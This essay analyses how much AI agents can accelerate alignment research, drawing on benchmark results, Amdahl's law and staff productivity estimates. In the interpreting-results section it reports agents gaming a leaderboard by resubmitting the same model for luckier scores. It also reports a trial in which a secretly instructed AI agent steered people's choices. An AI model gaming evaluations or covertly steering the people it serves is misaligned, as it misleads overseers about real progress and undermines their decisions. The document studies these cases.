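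Both models tested were about half as efficient in the harder version of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 needed slightly less computing time than the best human expert to reach the same result in the normal version, but almost twice as much in the harder one. The experts did only the normal version, so the harder-version result is not a fair comparison with people. The drop in efficiency could also be due to chance, because there were only four tasks.

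How the models built their measures may be more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data as a test, and its results on that data often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0, a newer model, often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test data. This is an improvement at a mild form of problem formulation, because the models only had to approximate a correct measure that already existed, while a team trying to define deception has no such measure.

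Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim to measure how well models choose problems worth solving. They mention other benchmarks of research judgement. In some of these, models rank finished papers or propose ideas that resemble later high-impact papers. Those benchmarks are more closely related to choosing problems, but their scores depend on what researchers in the field already admire.

iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models, which suggests that AI systems have difficulty even after someone has chosen the research question. The task combines design with ordinary software work, so a failure could come from either.

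### Choosing directions

Chen and colleagues tested whether their agents did better when an experienced researcher set the initial direction. They started 30 new runs from a human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first but could drop it later if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

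Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This holds at most for choosing a method, because in every run people had already decided which failure to work on and how to score it. The experiment did not test choices between projects, such as whether a team leader should pursue the false-claims project or a lie detector. The agents without a human idea had also read a survey full of other researchers' ideas, so, as Chen and colleagues accept, the comparison does not test whether human ideas help.

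Anthropic has tested smaller choices in its own research. It took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. The researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw each session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. The judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

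Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so this does not mean that Mythos Preview usually chooses better than a researcher. Suppose a researcher chooses well nine times out of ten and a model eight times out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a test made up only of the researcher's mistakes, the model would choose better about 80% of the time, even though it is worse overall.

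Anthropic makes the same caveat and uses the researcher's choice only as a baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, although with 129 moments each figure is uncertain by eight or nine points either way. A Claude model also did the judging. The sessions came from across Anthropic's research, not only alignment, and the choices were about what to try next within an investigation already chosen.

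TasteVal provides a fairer comparison with people. The model under test never writes code. It describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to do next. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and took the best human attempt as the standard. They compare how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

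$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

This is strong evidence that the best models can choose experiments well under favourable conditions. The tasks have quick, reliable scores, and each attempt uses a single GPU. They come from AI research in general, though one type involves training a model to resist adversarial prompts. The multiplier measures speed. It has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

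The models' experiments were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Of those, 72% combined existing components, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Perhaps inventions are unlikely in 40 hours on one GPU, in which case these results are weak evidence that AI can't yet produce new ideas.

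Chen and colleagues found something similar in alignment research. An AI judge gave the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking novelty scores of 39 and 42 out of 100, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the agents could use only methods that the judge scored as novel enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

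In practice, people still choose the research directions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, conclude from public sources that AI companies have delegated decisions to AI less than they have delegated doing or reviewing the work. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence by itself, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program. Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from are stronger evidence. According to iXBT, OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers attributed all the main ideas behind two recent models to people, while some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

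A person who formally makes a decision may still be following an AI system. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, a list of decisions made by people can overstate how much of the thinking they did.

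### Interpreting results

The models' clearest weakness in TasteVal was judging whether a result meant anything, which they did worse than the experts in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

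These observations come from reading transcripts, so they don't provide an error rate. Fable 5.1 still did about as well as the experts overall. Careless statistics probably do little harm when scores contain little noise, as in TasteVal. They could do more harm in the false-claims project. If the rate of false claims fell from 12% to 10% over a few hundred tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a team that didn't repeat the experiment might adopt a method that does nothing.

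Models are better at predicting results than this might suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. Even the best possible predictor would make some errors because of chance. Models have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between simply guessing that the score will stay the same and the best possible predictor.

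Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes understood chance and exploited it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent correctly described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so teaching it more statistics would not have helped. Only one such rerun reached the top three of a leaderboard, but anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have mistaken a luckier score for an improvement.

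OpenAI estimates that agents had a 58% success rate at analytical work between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar. That is higher than their rate for building infrastructure, which seems surprising if interpretation is one of the harder tasks. The category probably includes much routine analysis, such as working out why a run failed. Some mistaken analyses may also count as successes, because it is harder to tell whether an analysis is right than whether a program works.

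None of this evidence covers the interpretive work that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to supervise, which is judging what a set of honesty tests implies about a far more capable model. Nobody has the correct answers that a benchmark for this work would need. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues on this point and acknowledge that their own results may not generalise to such work.

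### Whole tasks

A research task that takes a person several hours usually mixes these kinds of work, so an agent's success on the whole task depends partly on its weakest skill. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours.

In the November report, the share of tasks that agents completed entirely on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Agents still failed or needed help with about two thirds of the longer tasks in October. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave them. The figures also cover all of OpenAI's research, and safety and alignment are only part of that.

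Anthropic reports a much higher figure for Claude, which in May 2026 succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that employees gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. The companies use different tasks and different judges, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence of whose agents are better.

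The speedup also depends on how much human time each intervention takes. Telling an agent that it has opened the wrong file takes ten seconds, while finding an error in an analysis that looks finished might take an afternoon. OpenAI's figure does not distinguish between the two. TechRadar notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that people must do substantial work to correct, which suggests that long interventions are not rare.

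The last column of the table rates how confidently one can say how well AI systems do each task in alignment research.

| Task | Best evidence | Alignment or AI research in general | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Agents reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on a hidden benchmark (Chen and colleagues). Success at routine work ranged from 25% to 79% (OpenAI) | Alignment for the ten failures, general for routine work | High where good benchmarks exist, moderate elsewhere |
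| Reviewing literature | Removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, in single runs (Chen and colleagues) | Alignment | Low |
| Formulating problems | Two models became about half as efficient when they had to devise their own measure (Jaffe and Sherburn) | General | Very low |
| Choosing directions | The best model chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (Jaffe and Sherburn). Human starting ideas did not improve results (Chen and colleagues) | General for the first, alignment for the second | Moderate for the next experiment, very low for which problem to work on |
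| Interpreting results | Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant (Jaffe and Sherburn) | General | Low for single results, very low for overall safety assessments |
| Whole tasks of four to eight hours | Agents completed 35% without help (OpenAI) | General | Moderate for routine research, low for alignment |

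## How much does one slow task limit the whole?

With more than two tasks, Amdahl's formula becomes

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{\frac{p_1}{s_1} + \frac{p_2}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{p_n}{s_n}}$$

Here p is a task's share of the original time, and s is its speedup. Each term in the denominator is the time a task takes after its speedup, as a fraction of the original total.

### An example with five tasks

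The numbers in this example are assumptions, because there are no good measurements for alignment research. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's catalogue of its own model R&D, which sorts the work into 378 kinds of task and weights each by staff time. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that Anthropic has published only aggregate figures.

The order of the speedups has more support than their sizes. It roughly follows the order in which Africa expects automation to arrive. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement about formalizations within 18 months.

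Suppose a project used to take 100 days:

| Task | Days without AI | Assumed speedup | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Reviewing literature | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Formulating problems | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Choosing directions | 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Interpreting results | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Whole project | 100 | 2.9 | 34.7 |

The project goes 2.9 times faster. The average speedup across tasks, weighted by each task's original time, is almost 10, so averaging researchers' reports about their separate tasks would overestimate the overall speedup by a factor of more than three.

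Experiments and literature take up only three days of the new total. If AI made both instantaneous, the project would still take almost 32 days, a speedup of 3.2. Raising the speedup of formulating problems from 1.5 to 3 would help more, bringing the overall speedup to 3.6.

The speedup has a ceiling of 3.2 because the time left in all three slow tasks adds up. If every other task took no time, choosing directions on its own would limit the speedup to 12, and formulating problems on its own would limit it to 7.5. A team that fixed only one of the three slow tasks would soon be limited by the other two.

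Even poor AI help with the slow tasks matters a lot. If AI gave no help with formulating, choosing and interpreting, the project would take 53 days and go only 1.9 times faster. Speeding up those tasks by 1.2 to 2 times raises the overall speedup to 2.9.

The assumed speedup for experiments may be too generous. AI can write the code in minutes, but a three-day training run still takes three days unless it gets more computing power. If eight of the original 40 days were spent waiting for runs, experiments could never go more than five times faster, and the whole project would go about 2.5 times faster. Checking also takes time, and four extra days of checking AI-written code would lower the overall speedup from 2.9 to 2.6. That loss is bigger than the gain from making experiments and literature work instantaneous.

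Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

The overall speedup also depends on how much of the project's time each task originally took. If experiments took 60%, formulating 10%, choosing 5% and interpreting 15%, the same speedups would make the project 4.5 times faster. If experiments took only 20%, formulating 30%, choosing 15% and interpreting 25%, it would be 2.1 times faster. Different kinds of alignment research could easily differ this much.

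### When researchers can change the mix

Amdahl's formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But if experiments become much easier to run, a team might run fifty instead of five and spend less time choosing them. How far extra experiments can replace careful selection in alignment research is disputed, but a simple model can show how much the overall speedup depends on it.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks. AI can do a share α of them, measured in work-hours, and only people can do the rest. Human and AI labour are interchangeable on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are only partly interchangeable with each other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace another. If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a team that divides its effort well will use about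 σ% more of it relative to the other.

At σ = 0, the team needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. This is Amdahl's case. Between 0 and 1, extra experiments can make up for some missing thought, but with sharply diminishing returns. The ceiling in this range is

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

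It compares the most research that people could produce with AI against what the same people would produce without it.

Suppose AI can do 80% of the work. People then put all their time into the remaining 20%, so each of those tasks gets five times as much human attention as before. At σ = 0, the ceiling on the speedup is 5. At higher values of σ, the abundant AI work on the other tasks makes up for some of the remaining shortage, which raises the ceiling to about 10 at σ = 0.3 and about 62 at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research. At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling, because enough of the fast work can make up for any shortage of the slow work.

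These ceilings assume unlimited computing power to run the AI labour. With a limited amount, the multiples for the same 80% are lower:

| AI labour, compared with the human team's | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 times as much | 5 | 10 | 33 |
| Unlimited (the ceiling) | 5 | 10 | 62 |

At σ = 0, AI labour equal to four times the team's is enough to reach the ceiling, and any more adds no further speedup. At σ = 0.61, even AI labour equal to a hundred times the team's reaches only about half the ceiling. A team with a small computing budget therefore benefits much less from a high ceiling. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power the experiments need, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

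### What is known about σ

No one has estimated σ for alignment research or, as Tadepalli says in an appendix, for AI research in general. He takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI. Two other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All three values draw on estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour across the economy, which may have little to do with how easily experiments substitute for a good research question.

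GATE's range for σ is 0.17 to 0.83. With 80% of the work automated, the ceiling ranges from about 7 to about 13,000. The formula shows how much the ceiling depends on σ, but it can't provide a forecast until somebody measures σ.

The closest measurement is of something slightly different, how well computing power for research substitutes for researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on AI companies, and the result depends on which of two reasonable measures of computing is used. Counting all research computing gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that computing substitutes very easily for researchers and implies no ceiling on the speedup. Counting how many experiments at the scale of the largest models a company could afford gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the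 estimate is within its margin of error of zero, which is Amdahl's case and implies the strictest possible ceiling.

Economists use similar models for the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call an elasticity below one "weak links". In their model, fitted to past US growth, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest.

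Tadepalli's model has another limitation for the present purpose, which is that AI either can or can't do a task. In the five-task example, AI helps a little with everything. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a formula in a July 2026 note that allows for this. For a researcher who used to spend a share β of her time on coding, and whose coding is now g times faster, the overall uplift U is

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

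At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's formula. It assumes that the researcher moves her time to wherever it is most useful. (At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is simply g to the power of β.)

The same formula works for five tasks, with one term for each. In the assumed example, the overall speedup rises from 2.9 at σ = 0 to 3.3 at σ = 0.3 and 4.0 at σ = 0.61. If experiments and literature took no time, the speedup would rise from 3.2 at σ = 0 to 9.4 at σ = 0.61. So σ has only a moderate effect on the speedup from the assumed tools, but a much larger effect on the maximum speedup that better coding agents alone could produce.

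### Eight times as much code

Kwa uses the formula to interpret a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He asks what this implies about serial researcher uplift, which he defines as how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do *everything* to benefit as much as they do from using AI. If AI is as useful as doubling the speed at which a researcher codes, thinks, writes and attends meetings, the uplift is 2.

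He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer from people he asked, and that AI speeds up only coding. At σ = 1, eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

He also tries other values of σ. The coding speedup isn't known, so he works out how large it must have been to produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
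|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, because two effects nearly cancel out. If σ is low, extra code isn't worth much, so researchers would spend less time coding and could only have produced eight times as much code if coding had become enormously faster. If σ is high, extra code is valuable, so they would spend most of their time on it and a smaller speedup would be enough. Kwa points out that this is a coincidence. The effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight, and less well for a much smaller or larger increase.

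The row for σ = 0 matches Amdahl's argument, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If other work used to take half of researchers' time, even instantaneous coding would only let them double that work, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, Kwa concludes that fixed proportions are impossible. He also argues that σ is at least 0.5, because he doesn't believe that coding has become more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time coding.

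This would be the best available evidence on σ if the new code were as useful per line as the old, but the new code is probably less useful. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa reports that his colleagues generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. People may also write more code than is useful because they enjoy writing it with AI.

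Kwa's estimate of the uplift from coding agents falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, and to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function. He still thinks the true uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. If AI also sped up all other tasks by a factor of 1.3, the σ = 1 estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

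Others at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush, whose comment Kwa includes in the note, thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times, after allowing for wordiness and code of very low value. With that figure, the formula gives an uplift of about 1.6 at σ = 1 and about 1.8 at σ = 0.3. It also no longer rules out a low σ, because at σ = 0.3 coding would need to be only about five times faster, which is quite believable. If the useful increase were twofold or less, even σ = 0 would be possible again. Kwa's argument against Amdahl's case therefore depends on how much of the extra code was worth having, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

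### A fourfold productivity gain

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a figure like this means little until one knows what people were estimating. He separates several things that "four times as productive" could mean:

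- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything. He calls this serial labour acceleration, and it is the same as Kwa's serial researcher uplift.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills. This is worth much less, because four people can't think through one problem four times as fast.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is also a weaker claim, because that work may include things nobody would have done without AI.
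- AI does three quarters of the work. This is hard to convert into a speedup at all, since people may spend much of their time working out what to ask for.

In the five-task example, a researcher who used AI mostly for experiments last week could truthfully say that the week's work went ten times faster, even though the whole project goes only 2.9 times faster.

Greenblatt then takes the strongest meaning, a serial labour acceleration of 4, and works out what it would do to AI progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. He estimates

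$$\text{research speedup} = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

where both inputs are multiples of their old level. Four times the labour with the same computing power gives about 2.15. Better research is also only one source of AI progress. He attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so progress overall would go about 1.75 times faster.

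This formula is the σ = 1 case, so it has no ceiling, but returns still diminish quickly. Greenblatt estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require accelerating labour by a factor of about 5.3. He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With those values, fourfold labour would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 or 2.6. He also expects the formula to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and it could fail earlier if labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other than he thinks.

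He didn't believe the labour acceleration was 4. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. By his formula, an acceleration of 1.55 would make AI research about 1.3 times faster and AI progress about 1.2 times faster. The 1.55 figure is also close to what Kwa's method gives with Rush's more sceptical figure for code, though this may be a coincidence.

We have good reasons to distrust the staff estimates, which may well be too high. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In one of its experiments, which Kwa describes, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.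 That was in 2025, and those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the error may be smaller here.

### The newest figures

By autumn 2026, staff estimates had risen much further. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Over the previous year, Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

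Slow tasks and limited computing power would make pace rise less than output, but Greenblatt's formula suggests that they explain only part of the gap between a twelvefold gain in output and a less than twofold gain in pace. Under the formula, twelvefold labour would make AI progress about 2.9 times faster, and a pace of 1.9 corresponds to labour acceleration of about 4.7. The staff may be overestimating, or answering one of the weaker questions on Greenblatt's list. Timing also matters, because the scores reflect a whole year of work, most of it with weaker models, and the earlier rate already included some help from AI.

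The pace of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Still, the pace of 1.9 is higher than the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

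METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop AI progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against a low limit on the speedup of AI research as a whole, at least in the near term. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The finding is also hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

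## Can more of the fast work make up for the slow work?

Amdahl's formula assumes that a project still needs as much of the slow work after automation as before. A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post doubts that most research is like this. In the commenter's view, a task is a bottleneck only if people must keep doing the same amount of it for every further unit of progress. A large amount of fast work might partly replace a slow task, or the task might never have been strictly necessary. For example, a team might discuss every experiment for a week because each one takes a month to run. If experiments take an hour, the team can skip most of the discussion and just run them.

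If half the work goes a hundred times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of just under 2. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, as in the simpler of the two models in METR (2026), the speedup would be 10. Which number is closer to the truth depends on what the slow work is for.

### Trying many directions instead of choosing well

In alignment research, the most promising substitute for slow work is to run many cheap experiments instead of choosing a few carefully. Suppose an experienced researcher's ideas work one time in five, and an AI agent's work one time in fifty. If each idea succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

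$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A researcher with time to test five ideas has a 67% chance of finding one that works. Each of the agent's ideas is a tenth as likely to work, but if it tests 150 of them, it has a 95% chance of finding one that does.

This helps only if the team can tell which idea worked. Suppose the team's test passes one bad idea in twenty. About three of the agent's 150 ideas are good and 147 are bad, so about ten pass, including seven bad ones. Sorting them out is slow work. Of the researcher's five ideas, one good one would pass, along with an average of only 0.2 bad ones. A test can be good enough for someone who chooses ideas carefully and still be too weak for a brute-force search. Repeating the test would remove random errors, but an idea that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test will pass every time.

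Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them, as Leike also said in 2022. If so, agents that could try all of these directions would greatly reduce the need to choose among them, but would also produce many more results for someone to judge.

### Moving people to the slow tasks

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post asks whether a company would move resources to a bottleneck, but wonders whether organisations can adapt quickly enough. The ceiling in Amdahl's law already assumes that resources move this way, so moving them does not raise it.

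Moving people from automated work to the slower work helps a team reach the ceiling set by Amdahl's law, but doesn't raise it. Suppose five members of a team write code while the other five interpret the results, and coding becomes instantaneous. If the coders can't do anything else, the other five take as long as before, and the project doesn't speed up. If the coders switch to interpretation, are equally good at it, and can divide the work with the other five, the project goes twice as fast, which is the ceiling.

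### Taking on larger problems

A comment on Redwood Research's site points out that AI also changes what work a company does. A team with much faster experiments may prefer to do more work in the same time than to finish the same project sooner, which is the case Gustafson's law (1988) covers. Suppose a team still works for 100 days and spends half of them on experiments, which now run ten times faster. It does as much work as it would have done in 550 days at the old pace.

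All of the extra work is experiments, so its value depends on the question they address. The team studying false claims could repeat its experiment on ten models with many random seeds, which would make the finding much more reliable, but the team would still be asking the same question. *The Novelty Bottleneck* says that Gustafson's law describes getting more out of existing knowledge, not exploring new territory.

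Gustafson's law fits a team that wants to check as many models as possible for known failures, while Amdahl's law fits a team that has to find out whether one particular model is safe before the company releases it. Running ten times as many experiments might improve the second team's answer, but the team can't give an answer until it has finished the slow work too.

### Human effort that grows with the task

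Larger problems may also need more human time. The model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so she has to specify it. She also has to check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces. The model assumes that all of this grows in proportion to the task, so total human effort is

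$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where the three c terms are the effort of checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. A task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better agents make every task cheaper for people, but they don't change this proportion.

The paper's simulations compare two agents on tasks where 30% of the decisions are novel. With the weaker agent, people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision. Under the paper's settings, about 0.49 goes to correcting errors, 0.30 to specifying and 0.05 to checking. With a much better agent, the total falls to 0.36, but specifying still takes 0.30. Further improvements to the agent would save little effort unless it also learned to predict more of what people want.

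The paper acknowledges that its model's assumptions could fail. One high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions, so human effort would grow more slowly than the task. An agent might also learn during the task and face fewer and fewer novel decisions. The paper describes this as the most likely way for the model to become wrong.

Automated tests are a bigger problem for the model than the paper acknowledges. The paper accepts that tests can remove most of the checking, but argues that people must still specify the novel part, because a test can recognise a right answer without supplying it. That matters for someone with one attempt, but an agent with 150 attempts can find the answer by trying things until one passes. People specify success once, when they write the test, so their effort need not grow with the number of attempts. The paper's formula partly reflects this, since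 a perfect test and the assumed self-correction rate reduce the effective novel share from 30% to 6%. The model is therefore most convincing for work that has no good test.

### Dividing the work among many agents

Brute force also requires many agents to do different useful things. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this requirement limits research even when people are no longer involved. Unlike a second robot factory, which doubles output, a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can split the research into different tasks and combine the results.

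Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of putting many researchers to work at once. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Researchers can't all work at once partly because some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a team run more experiments side by side, but each experiment takes as long as before. Agents also need to coordinate so that they avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

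Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment had a small version of this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* says that each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. For example, one was told to use interpretability tools and another to think about reweighting the training data. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the number of agents at nine. A few sentences from a person were enough for nine agents, but somebody or something would have to find thousands of worthwhile starting points for nine thousand.

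Nobody knows how many agents alignment research could use. Trammell says the question has barely been studied, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when the extra ones stop helping. He also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more in the past, and that AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same context and share all their logs. Given his argument, there is probably a limit, but we have no good reason yet to think alignment research is close to it.

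### Thinking that has to happen in sequence

An older argument holds that alignment is short of serial work, meaning thinking in which each step depends on the one before. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI means "friendly AI"), Yudkowsky (2013) thought the most likely reason for failure was how much serial research a theory of stable self-improvement would need. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion about economic growth depended on many claims that were unlikely to all be true.

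Soares (2022) later quantified the idea with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding another person would save no time, and neither would having AI do all 900 person-years of the other work, because the long pieces would still take 25 years. Those 900 person-years are 90% of the work, and putting 90% into Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 10, but the maximum for this team is 1. The formula uses the share of the project's time that automation could remove, which here is zero.

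Soares thinks that work on the behaviour of existing models is fairly easy to do in parallel, that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial, and that much current alignment work is in between. He also argues that a field can build on a subtly wrong idea for years, until a new generation of researchers replaces it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that his examples are all mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering is much easier to speed up with more people, as in wartime. Someone replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Both points seem right, so the serial argument is much stronger for conceptual alignment research than for experiments. Another objection in the comments is that prioritizing serial work assumes people know which serial work to do. A hundred quick experiments might show that a concept is useless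 before someone spends ten years on it.

Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, made a different reply to Yudkowsky. If each person gets more done, one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, which helps the projects that are hard to divide. Grace was writing about economic growth, but the same applies to a researcher with AI tools. If the researcher used to spend half her time coding and can now spend all her time thinking about one long problem, a piece of work that took 25 years might take 12 or 13.

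Grace says her reply would fail if growth sped up many things but not people's ability to think. She didn't find that obviously true of growth. Uneven automation comes much closer to that case, which is why the gain in this example stops at a factor of two.

### The exchange over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast of how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. It estimates that people would need well over a century to build superintelligence without AI help or additional computing power. Its forecast is much shorter because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research, by a factor of 5 once AI can outdo the best human coders and eventually by a factor of 250 or more.

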